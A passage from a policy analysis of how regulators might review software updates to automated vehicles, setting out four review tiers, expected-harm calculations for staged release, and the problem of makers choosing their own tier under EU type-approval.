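A short deadline has a price, since a reviewer with three days will find less than one with thirty. Suppose c drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Waiting three days costs 3. At r = 10 the hurried review avoids harm of only 1.4, so it isn't worth having. At r = 200 it avoids 28 and is well worth three days. The deadline should therefore depend on the kind of change as well as on the urgency, and the calculation suggests roughly four tiers:

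| Kind of update | Harm from waiting | Possible regression | Suitable route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction to conventional code with traceable effects | High | Mild | Release at once and file the evidence afterwards |
| Correction that retrains the driving model | High | Severe | Switch the function off if possible, then a review of a few days and a staged release |
| New function or wider driving conditions | None, or a lost benefit | Severe | Full prior approval |
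| Change unrelated to driving or to any approval | None | Mild | No contact, with later sampling |

Staged release belongs in the second row. With r = 200, sending an update to every car at once produces an expected regression harm of 0.05 × 200 × 14 = 140. A 30-day review that catches half of the faults cuts that to 70 but adds 30 for the wait, for a total of 100. If the maker instead sends the fix to a tenth of the fleet for 14 days, regression harm falls to 14, and leaving the old fault in the other cars for that time adds 12.6, for a total under 27. This generously assumes that a tenth of the fleet reveals the fault as quickly as the whole fleet would, which is not true of rare faults. For common faults, staging leads to much less expected harm than review, and an authority could ask for both.

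The weak point in any tiered system is that the maker chooses the tier. A company in a hurry could call a new function a correction, or bundle it with a real one. Tesla's November update combined a lower speed margin with a new product name, which was harmless, but Waymo sent its school-bus fix together with other changes to driving behaviour. An urgent route should therefore accept only updates that contain the correction and whatever it needs to work. This is difficult to verify for a learned model, so the maker should at least have to show which training data it added.

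A vote of member states would be much slower than RDW's assessment. EU-wide approval of Tesla's system needs votes in favour from at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the approval includes detailed conditions, such as the 10 per cent margin, changing one later might take another vote, even when the change makes the cars safer. Governments could avoid this by writing the conditions as limits that a maker may tighten without asking permission.
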